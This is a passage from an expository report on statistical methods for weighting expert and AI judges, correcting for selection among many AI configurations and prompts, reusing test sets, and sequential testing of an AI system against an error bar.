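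The total number of forecasts can make such a comparison look more precise than it is. *The Copier Line* (2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench, uses 423,396 resolved forecasts from 572 entries, or about 740 per entry, on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. Many entries answer the same questions, and hundreds of forecasts on one election depend on a single outcome.

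The human data in the comparison are fewer and older than the AI data. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, in a round of 200 questions, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their results with those of AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Until humans answer more questions, additional AI forecasts can reduce uncertainty about the AI systems much more than uncertainty about the people.

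## Can a few cases also decide how much weight each judge gets?

Suppose the plant asks five engineers, or five AI systems, how long a leaking seal will last, and gets five different ranges. To combine them into one forecast, it can use *equal weights*, where every judge counts the same, or *performance weights*, where judges who did better on the seed questions count for more. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, ask whether an expert whose answers to the seed questions were badly overconfident should influence the final forecast as much as one whose answers were accurate. Most people would say no, but the weights have to come from the same ten or so questions that often fail to expose an overconfident expert.

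### How performance weights work

In Cooke's classical model, an expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, α. The analyst divides each weight by the total and uses the resulting shares to average the experts' probabilities. Averaging the end points of their ranges instead would be a mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a forecast that covers both ranges.

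The cut-off α can matter more than the scores. The next table shows the weights of three imaginary experts.

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Weight with no cut-off | Cut-off of 0.05 | Cut-off of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.0 | 72% | 73% | 100% |
| B | 0.10 | 1.5 | 27% | 27% | 0% |
| C | 0.002 | 2.0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each possible level, scores the resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the level with the best score. The method needs a cut-off so that, in the long run, experts get the most weight by stating what they really believe, but the theory does not fix its level. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) credits the statistician Simon French with the idea of optimising the level, and notes that some analysts prefer a cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some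 weight.

An optimised cut-off often excludes experts with good scores. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, says that this does not mean rejecting them, because the remaining experts already capture what the excluded experts contributed.

### How one question can move the weights

Eudisp, a European and American study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, had eight experts and 23 seed questions. That is more than twice the usual number, but the experts' weights were still unstable. Cooke recalculated them 23 times, leaving out a different question each time. Some of the results are below.

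| Question left out | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 | Expert 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 | 50% | 13% | 0% | 37% |
| 22 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Expert 4's weight ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on a single question. Expert 8 had no weight when all 23 questions were used, but more than a third of the weight when question 21 was left out.

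The weights jump because the calibration score is a p-value, which changes quickly when one more answer falls outside a range. Take the expert from the previous section, whose ten true values fell 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the four bins, giving a score of 0.10. Removing one of the four questions whose true value fell outside the expert's range would raise the score to 0.27, while removing one of the six whose true value fell inside would lower it to 0.06. The optimised cut-off makes this worse, since a small change in score can take an expert from a large weight to none.

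A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts answer 16 questions. Cooke and his co-authors calculated the experts' weights from 13 of the questions, and repeated this for all 560 possible sets of 13. Twelve experts never received any weight. Seven of the other eight received all the weight in some cases and none in others. They conclude that tests of this kind can validate the method but not a particular set of weights.

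Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the true values fell within each expert's distribution in the same ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained only 2%. The experts may differ by more than the 2% figure suggests, because this measure shows whether they tend to guess too high or too low, not whether their ranges are too narrow. The result still shows how much a short test depends on which questions the analyst chooses.

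Unstable weights do not always make the combined forecast unstable, because one good expert can replace another. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on 49 studies, found that combinations with an optimised cut-off were among the most robust when a question or an expert was removed.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when they scored both on the questions used to set the weights. That comparison favours performance weights because the analyst fitted them to those answers. A fair test needs new questions, but the quantities that experts forecast often cannot be observed for many years. Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

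In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) left out one seed question (a question with a known answer) at a time, set the judges' weights from the rest, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would happen about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. They then extended it to 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009), and the difference was no longer significant. They questioned whether seed questions were worth the effort.

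Cooke divided the seed questions of 13 larger studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He gives a probability of 0.0012 for a result at least this good if the methods were equal, but that treats the two halves of a study as independent when they share the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. Ignoring the splits, nine or more wins in 11 would happen by chance about 3% of the time. In one of the nine, both methods had calibration scores of 0.001 or less, so neither forecast deserved much trust.

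Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried every possible split in 62 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45. According to Cooke, the combined score (calibration multiplied by information) for performance weights averaged 2.46 times that for equal weights. Colson and Cooke later gave the ratio as 2.25 and reported minor coding errors. Some of the 62 were parts of larger studies with the same experts. When those and the studies that Colson and Cooke analysed separately are excluded, performance weights did better in 31 of 40.

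| Analysis | Questions used to set the weights | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 studies |
| Lin and Cheng | All but one | No significant difference in 40 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible number | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 42 of 49 studies |

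The last row includes the 33 studies in the row above. Cooke, who devised the method, is an author of three of these analyses. The two less favourable ones come from researchers who did not help devise it. The data are public, though, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain 42 wins in 49.

The size of the advantage is less impressive. In the 33 studies, performance weights had a combined score 3.36 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.44 times on new ones. All of the remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights on new questions, 0.43 against 0.54, but about twice the information, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Cooke's combined score can be higher for narrower ranges even when they are less well calibrated. A plant concerned mainly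 about overconfidence might not want that tradeoff, especially since the calibration scores came from only a few test questions per study, too few to reveal much overconfidence.

### Why leave-one-out counts against performance weights

Cooke argues that Clemen's method is biased. When the analyst leaves out a question, experts who answered it badly gain weight relative to those who answered it well. The combination that predicts the missing answer therefore gives too much weight to the experts who got it wrong.

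His example uses a coin and two experts. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.2. Each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights, and the combined probability of heads is 0.5.

Now leave out one of the tails. The remaining five heads and four tails are four times as probable under the first expert's view (0.8/0.2), so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The combined probability of heads becomes

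0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the missing tail gets a probability of only 0.32. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so each of the ten tosses gets a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.5 under equal weights. Over ten tosses, the penalty is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1/87.

The example exaggerates the bias because it assumes exactly five heads, which a fair coin gives only a quarter of the time. If we average over all possible results on a logarithmic scale, leave-one-out assigns the actual outcome a probability of 0.43. Weights based on nine tosses would do just as badly on a new toss, so this part of the penalty is justified. But the argument for leave-one-out holds only for scores that add up question by question. Cooke's calibration score depends on all the answers together, so his objection still applies to tests that use it.

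### Why ten questions cannot do both jobs

Splitting the questions into two larger groups reduces this bias but leaves fewer questions for each job. If researchers split ten questions in half, they have five to identify the good experts and five to test whether the weights worked. Cooke calculated that, with five test questions per study, it would take eight studies to tell a perfectly calibrated forecaster from a severely overconfident one, and 75 to tell the same forecaster from a mildly overconfident one. Performance weights and equal weights usually differ by no more than the perfectly calibrated and mildly overconfident forecasters do, so a single study cannot show which weighting is better.

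Cooke therefore recommended keeping at least eight and preferably nine questions for the test. In a typical study with ten questions, that leaves one or two to set the weights. He describes a study of surgery for fistula, a childbirth injury, in which all eight experts did poorly on the full set of ten. Weights based on one or two questions beat equal weights only 38% of the time, perhaps because an expert who got lucky on those questions received most of the weight.

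Colson and Cooke later chose the opposite split, using 80% of the questions to set the weights, because weights based on fewer questions varied too much. With ten questions, this leaves two for the test. That can work when researchers pool dozens of studies, but a plant has only one study. The plant would need at least 16 or 17 questions to follow both recommendations, with eight to set the weights and eight or nine for the test, and Eudisp's weights were unstable even with 22.

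### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The same difficulty arises whenever people fit weights to a small amount of data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict professors' ratings of 111 graduate students from information known at admission, namely their test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Weights fitted on half the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48, and the admissions committee's judgments, available for only 23 students, gave 0.19.

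Dawes concluded that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones. The example had about 18 per predictor, and equal weights still did better. Equal weights work well only if people have first chosen the right predictors and know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, a requirement Dawes stressed.

Economists call a similar result the *forecast combination puzzle*. Simple averages of forecasts often beat averages with estimated weights, even though the best possible weights can never do worse than equal ones. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that estimated weights are often further from the best ones than equal weights are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, adds that this explains the puzzle only if the best weights would improve little on equal ones.

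A simple case with two forecasts, the set-up that *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) also uses, shows how these two effects compare. Suppose two judges estimate how many days a seal will last. Their errors are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero, and have standard deviations of 10 and 12 days. If the first judge has weight w, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

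w² × 100 + (1 − w)² × 144

The best weight for the first judge is 144/244, or 59%, which gives an average squared error of 59.0. Equal weights give 61.0, so unequal weights can reduce the error by at most about 3%.

The plant does not know the best weight and has to estimate it from n known-answer cases. If it fits weights for m judges by least squares, the standard method, estimation error raises the average squared error above the best possible level by a factor of

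1 + (m − 1)/(n − m)

With two judges and ten cases, that is 1 + 1/8, and the average squared error rises to 66.4. Fitted weights do not beat equal weights until the plant has 32 cases. It would need 124 cases with five judges and the same possible gain, and 278 with ten judges.

The result is very different if one judge is much worse. With standard deviations of 10 and 20 days, equal weights give an average squared error of 125, while the best weights give 80. Fitted weights then outperform equal weights after only four cases.

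This helps explain the results for Cooke's method. Experts in his studies differ greatly in calibration, so even a rough measurement of it can be useful. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights helped most when the best expert was very good. In studies where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score for performance weights on new questions was 2.1 times that for equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies.

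The gain is smaller for anyone who wants only a best guess. Across 570 questions, the usual practice of averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, even though they were calculated from the same questions. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

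Cooke and his co-authors also make a more general argument against equal weights. They shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times to see what the scores would look like if experts differed only by luck. In 42 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the middle of the shuffled results. This is good evidence that experts really do differ. They also take it as evidence that performance weights are better than equal weights, but that does not follow. In the seal example, the judge with the larger errors really is worse, yet with fewer than 32 cases the plant does better to weight both judges equally.

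### Shrinking the weights towards equality

The plant does not have to choose between fitted and equal weights. It can move each fitted weight part of the way back towards equality, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. With two judges, the formula is

new weight = 50% + k × (fitted weight − 50%)

where k is between 0, which gives equal weights, and 1, which gives the fitted ones. In the first seal example, the best k is about (n − 2)/(n + 28). The plant would treat equal weights as if they had the support of about 30 earlier cases.

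| Known-answer cases | Error with fitted weights | Error with equal weights | Best k | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 0.21 | 60.6 |
| 20 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 0.38 | 60.3 |
| 32 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 0.50 | 60.0 |
| 100 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 0.77 | 59.5 |

If fitting to ten cases gives the first judge a weight of 80%, the plant should use about 56%. The last column assumes that the plant knows the best k, which depends on how much the judges differ. But a wrong guess does little harm here. With ten cases and a k of 0.5, the average squared error would be 61.4, only slightly worse than with equal weights and much better than with fitted weights.

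### Panels of AI graders and weighted rubrics

Developers face the same choice when several AI graders mark a system's answers, or when one grader uses a rubric (a list of criteria that each count toward the total score). They can weight every grader or criterion equally, or tune the weights until the totals match a set of expert labels.

By Dawes's rule, a rubric with ten criteria needs 150 to 200 labelled cases before tuning is likely to help. If ten graders give numerical marks and the developer fits their weights on 30 labelled cases, the average squared error will be about 45% (9/20) above the best possible level, by the same formula as for the two judges. Equal weights would do better unless the graders were very uneven.

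Tuning the weights is even harder if the graders only mark decisions right or wrong and the system is rarely wrong. Suppose one grader catches 90% of wrong decisions and another catches 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of ten wrong decisions, the worse grader will catch more than the better one 16% of the time and the same number 21% of the time. If the system is wrong on 5% of reports, the plant would need about 200 labelled decisions to find ten wrong ones.

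Mani and colleagues found in 2025 that even a single weight can cause problems with 20 expert labels. Tuned weights may also not work for another system, because a grader's accuracy can depend on which system's answers it marks, as it did in Fiedler's 2026 study. A plant that replaces its system should therefore recheck its graders.

Equal weights can do worse than the better judge alone when graders share mistakes, as AI models trained on similar data may. If the errors of the two judges with standard deviations of 10 and 12 had a correlation of 0.9, equal weights would give an average squared error of 115, compared with 100 for the better judge. Fitted weights would beat equal ones after eight cases, but the best weights would be 129% and −29%. The plant would then subtract part of the second judge's estimate, which helps only while the two judges keep making the same mistakes. Adding a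 different kind of grader, or dropping one that mostly repeats another's mistakes, is safer than using a negative weight.

For a small panel, the plant should usually set equal weights and a rule for removing judges in advance, and the rule should remove a judge only for very poor results. The plant can then use nearly all of its known-answer cases to test the panel as a whole. If an equally weighted panel is tested on all 59 settled reports, a perfect score gives an upper confidence bound of 5.0%. If the plant uses 30 of those reports to tune the weights, a perfect score on the remaining 29 gives a bound of 9.8%, which would not meet the bar.

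## What changes when the best of many systems is picked on the same cases?

Choosing between systems can use up a plant's settled reports, just as fitting weights can. Suppose the engineers try 20 *configurations*, each a model with its own prompt, settings and tools, on the same reports and keep the one that scores best. It may be the best of the 20, or it may have scored highest by luck.

### How much the winner's score overstates its accuracy

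Suppose 20 configurations are each right on 80% of cases. On a test of 50 cases, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 90%, even though no configuration is better than any other.

Testing more systems also makes it more likely that at least one reaches a pass mark by chance. A configuration that is wrong on exactly 5% of reports has a 4.8% chance of getting 59 in a row right. With 20 such configurations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰, or 63%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, where δ is one configuration's chance of passing and N is the number of configurations.

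Configurations built on similar models tend to fail on the same cases, which leaves less room for one of them to be lucky alone.

| Overlap in errors | Average score of the winner, if all are right 80% of the time | Chance that at least one passes 59 reports, if all are at the 5% bar |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 90% | 63% |
| Half of each configuration's errors are on cases that all get wrong | 87% | 22% |
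| All errors are the same | 80% | 5% |

Choosing the configuration with the best score is still worthwhile when the configurations differ in true accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. On 50 cases, only a third of the variance in their scores comes from true differences (4² / (4² + 5.7²)). The winner will lead the average by about 13 points, but only about 4 will carry over to new cases. With 200 cases, the lead will be about 9 points, of which about 6 will carry over.

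Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top score was inflated on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of tasks, found the system that scored highest on it, and measured how far that score exceeded the same system's score on all the tasks. They then scaled the excess down to estimate the inflation on the full benchmark. Because every system was scored on the same subset, the method accounts for systems' tendency to fail on the same tasks.

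The estimated inflation in the winner's score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, which was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

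### A fresh set or a correction

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of reports and test it on another. The second test involves only one configuration, so 59 fresh reports without an error are enough for the 5% bar, however the engineers found the winner. But if the winner fails and they try the runner-up on the same 59 reports, they have tested two configurations and need a stricter rule.

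The engineers can also test all 20 on the same reports and correct for the number tried. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable 5% risk by the number of configurations, N, so each one has to pass at a risk of 0.05/N. The zero-error rule then becomes

n ≥ ln(0.05/N) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the bar. The chance that at least one configuration passes is then no more than 5% if all of them are at the bar, whether or not they share errors.

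| Configurations tried | Reports needed with no errors | Chance of at least one pass with only 59 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 5% |
| 5 | 90 | 22% |
| 20 | 117 | 63% |
| 100 | 149 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 194 | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that every configuration is exactly at the bar and that their errors are independent. The number of reports needed grows with the logarithm of the number of configurations, so trying ten times as many configurations adds only about 45 reports. But the longer test also rejects more good systems. A configuration that is wrong on 1% of reports has a 55% chance of passing with 59 reports and a 31% chance with 117.

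### Learn-Then-Test

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) calls ordinary tuning "best-effort" because it looks for the best score without limiting the chance that the chosen configuration is unacceptable. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Learn-Then-Test method, which looks for every configuration that the evidence shows to be good enough. At the plant, this method would work as follows.

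1. The engineers list the configurations before they see any results, and presume that each one is above the 5% bar.
2. They run them all on the same reports. For each, they calculate a p-value, the probability that a configuration exactly at the bar would make so few errors.
3. They approve configurations by a rule that keeps the chance of even one false licence at or below 5%. The Bonferroni correction is one such rule.
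4. They deploy any approved configuration they like. They may pick the cheapest, or the one with the best score on the same reports, because the guarantee covers the whole approved list.

The guarantee concerns only the bar, so the best score on the list is still likely to be too high.

*Fixed-order testing* is another rule for the third step and needs no correction for the number of configurations tried. The engineers set the order in advance, test each configuration at the full 5% risk, and stop at the first failure. A false licence can happen only if the first unacceptable configuration in the order passes, since otherwise testing stops there, and that configuration has at most a 5% chance of passing.

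Some settings have a natural order. Suppose the system gives each decision a confidence score and refers a report to a person whenever the score is below a threshold. A stricter threshold means fewer wrong decisions by the system but more work for people. The engineers test four thresholds on 124 reports, starting with the strictest.

| Confidence required | Wrong decisions by the system | p-value | Fixed order (limit 0.05) | Bonferroni (limit 0.0125) |
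|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.002 | approve | approve |
| 95% | 1 | 0.013 | approve | reject |
| 90% | 2 | 0.0495 | approve | reject |
| 80% | 5 | 0.41 | reject and stop | reject |

With fixed-order testing, the plant can use the 90% threshold instead of the 99% threshold that the Bonferroni correction requires, so it can refer fewer reports to people.

Fixed-order testing may approve nothing if a poor configuration comes first, because its failure ends the test. The next table gives the chance of approving a good configuration when the plant has 20 configurations and 117 settled reports.

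| Method | One is wrong on 1% of reports and the rest on 10% | All are wrong on 2%, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on 58 reports, test the winner on 59 | 48% | 30% |
| Test all on 117 with the Bonferroni correction | 31% | 86% |
| Test in a fixed order on 117, allowing one error each | 67% if the good one is first | 32% |

Fixed-order testing is therefore the most efficient method when the engineers have good reason to favour one configuration, such as its results on other data. The Bonferroni correction is better when many configurations are good and make different errors. If all 20 configurations made the same errors, the 86% for Bonferroni would fall to 9%.

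### When each result suggests the next prompt

Both rules require a list of systems that does not depend on the results. But an engineer often reads the system's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and tries again on the same cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this *adaptive* reuse. An engineer who has tried 20 prompts this way would have to correct for every prompt they might have tried, not just those 20, because different results would have led to different prompts.

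Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small language models improve their own prompts over 20 rounds. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current prompt if it scored higher on a small set of questions. They then tested the final prompt on 600 other questions. When the small set had 16 questions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the other 600, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions in the set, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

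On one task, sorting bank customers' requests, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the 600 questions showed no real change. In the experiments that Hu and Tang examined closely, most rewrites after the first round made the prompt worse, so a rewrite that looked better was often lucky. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better final prompts overall. A larger question set produced better final prompts on one task, but not on school mathematics.

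Established tools for tuning prompts can mislead in the same way. GEPA rewrites a prompt after analysing its failures and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. When Hu and Tang gave it an already good prompt and 16 validation questions, the validation scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions, the validation scores rose by 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real improvements were 0.8 and 1.9 points.

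A small set can also hide differences between systems. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by more than eight points on 120 other examples.

Tuning does not always cause a large gap. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes and found little difference on 150 new ones. But it measured how well the prompts' outputs agreed with each other, not whether they were right.

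Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's own score was on average 1 to 3 points higher than their reference value. That gap probably exaggerates the role of luck, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The researchers got a fairer measure of luck by choosing the winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, repeated over ten splits. The winner's own score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that estimate.

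A fresh set of cases remains the safest remedy. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest prompts on 64 questions that were not used in tuning. This removed the reported gain's average bias and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still too large for a decision about a 5% threshold, so the plant would need its 59 fresh reports as well.

### Can a test set be safe to reuse?

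The plant can reuse a test set if the engineers learn very little from each attempt. Suppose a colleague keeps the 117 reports and tells them only whether a configuration passed, and they stop at the first pass. Until then, every answer is "fail", so the contents of the reports can't affect which configuration they try next. The correction for 20 configurations therefore covers up to 20 attempts. The engineers can still study mistakes on other reports.

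If they also saw which of the 117 reports each configuration got wrong, a single result could take 2¹¹⁷ different forms. Dwork and colleagues proved that, in general, results that take k bits to describe can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next steps, all of which the correction has to cover.

They also proposed a *reusable holdout*, which answers an unlimited variety of questions from a protected set of cases. The engineers could examine a training set freely but reach the holdout set only through a program. The program compares each new configuration's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which the engineers already know. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

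This method requires a very large number of cases even for a few questions, though the number grows only slowly as questions are added. For 20 questions, a budget of one, and answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 4.5 million cases. That bound is conservative and the real requirement is probably much lower, but the method still suits large data sets far better than a plant's settled reports.

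*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a scoring method of the same name for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many times against one hidden test set. Entrants see a new score only when it clearly beats their previous best. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the acceptable error, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error would therefore take about eight times as many cases, and an entrant with many accounts weakens the method's protection.

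*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that when a benchmark reports separate scores on several criteria and users can weight them as they like, the number of cases needed to reuse it safely can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Reporting only clear improvements may not be enough in that situation.

Repeated use has distorted results on popular benchmarks less than this theory might suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises the findings of Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy fell noticeably on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. This suggests that repeated use of the old sets was not the main cause of the fall. One explanation, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that models trained on the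 same benchmark make similar predictions, so picking the best one benefits less from luck.

The size of the test set also matters. If 1,000 classifiers were each right on 75% of images and made independent errors, the best score on a test of 50,000 images would be only about 0.6 percentage points too high. These findings therefore offer little reassurance to a developer who tunes a prompt on 50 cases.

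### Attempts that a developer does not disclose

Anyone who sees only the winning result cannot correct for the number of attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

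The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect its score. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company could have gained four places by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Part of that larger gap may reflect a real difference in quality, so picking the best of several different versions can also find a better model.

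Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. Their main recommendations, to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, would help readers judge a winning score. A plant should likewise ask a supplier how many configurations it tried before one got 59 out of 59. If the supplier can't say, the plant should test the system on reports the supplier has never seen.

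### Systems that return the best of many answers

Selection can also happen inside a system. Some AI systems generate many candidate answers to each question, score them, and return the highest-scoring one. If the plant's system always generates 100 candidates, the engineers can test it like any other by checking the answer it returns for each report. Problems arise when they test it with one number of candidates and deploy it with another.

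*The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) studied 127 school mathematics problems. When the number of candidate answers from a smaller model increased from one to 4,096, average accuracy rose from 77% to 88%. But accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on 14 of the problems, including one where it fell by 48 points. If a wrong answer tends to get the highest score on a problem, having more candidates makes the system more likely to return it.

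Tests with few candidates are therefore little help in predicting what happens with many. In a second experiment, on programming tasks, Fitas took a model's average accuracy with one to eight candidates and calculated that it was compatible with accuracies from 19% to 99% with 100 candidates. The extremes are mathematically possible but not likely, and the actual figure was 72%.

Checking more answers at random would be an inefficient way to close the gap. With 100 candidates, the returned answer comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, but only about five of 500 randomly chosen answers would. Fitas instead recorded each candidate's rank and used importance sampling to check more of the high-scoring ones. One set of 500 checks could then be used to estimate accuracy for any number of candidates from one to 100. The method cut the largest error across that range, measured at its 95th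 percentile, from 14 points with random checking to 6 for the smaller model, and from 8 points to 5 for a larger one.

For candidates generated independently, with a known spread of scores, the squared error of the best such method is roughly proportional to

(1 + ln N)/T + N/M

where N is the largest number of candidates the system may use, T is the number of answers checked and M is the number generated for the test. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore requires about 2.4 times as many checks for the same precision, but 100 times as many generated answers. This suits a plant where investigators' time costs far more than computing.

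## Can testing stop as soon as the result looks clear?

Settling reports takes time, so the plant would like to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. The fixed plans don't allow this, because the engineers must choose one in advance.

Suppose they instead recalculate the upper confidence bound after every report and approve the system as soon as the bound falls to 5%. A system with no errors then passes at report 59, one with a single error passes at report 93, and so on through the fixed plans. Under any one of these plans, a system with a true error rate of exactly 5% has just under a 5% chance of passing. Checking after every report lets it pass under any of them, so its overall chance of passing is higher than 5%.

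| Reports checked so far | Chance that a system wrong on 5% of reports has already passed |
|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 9.3% |
| 181 | 11.7% |
| 234 | 13.5% |

The chance of a false positive keeps growing with further checks. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) simulated stopping as soon as the result looked clear, using a 2% limit and recalculating the exact bound after every five cases. This procedure wrongly approved 33% of systems that were exactly at the limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports 37.6% false positives for an ordinary test with 100 looks at the data. Zhou and colleagues point out that a false positive is eventually certain if the number of looks is unlimited.

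### Wald's test and the e-process

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a test that lets engineers check the results after every case. It compares two error rates, here the 5% bar and the 1% the plant hopes for. The measure of evidence starts at 1. After each report, the engineers multiply it by the probability of that result at a 1% error rate, divided by its probability at 5%.

- A correct answer multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042.
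- An error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

Testers approve the system when its evidence score reaches 20, which takes 73 correct answers in a row. One error cuts the score to a fifth of its value, and the system needs about 39 more correct answers to make up for it.

| Errors so far | Reports needed in a fixed plan | Reports needed with running evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
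| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% limit on false licences, since 1/0.05 = 20. For a system exactly at the bar, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one euro has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros, no matter when they stop, because a higher chance would let them end with more than one euro on average. If the system is worse than the bar, the game is unfavourable and the chance is lower still.

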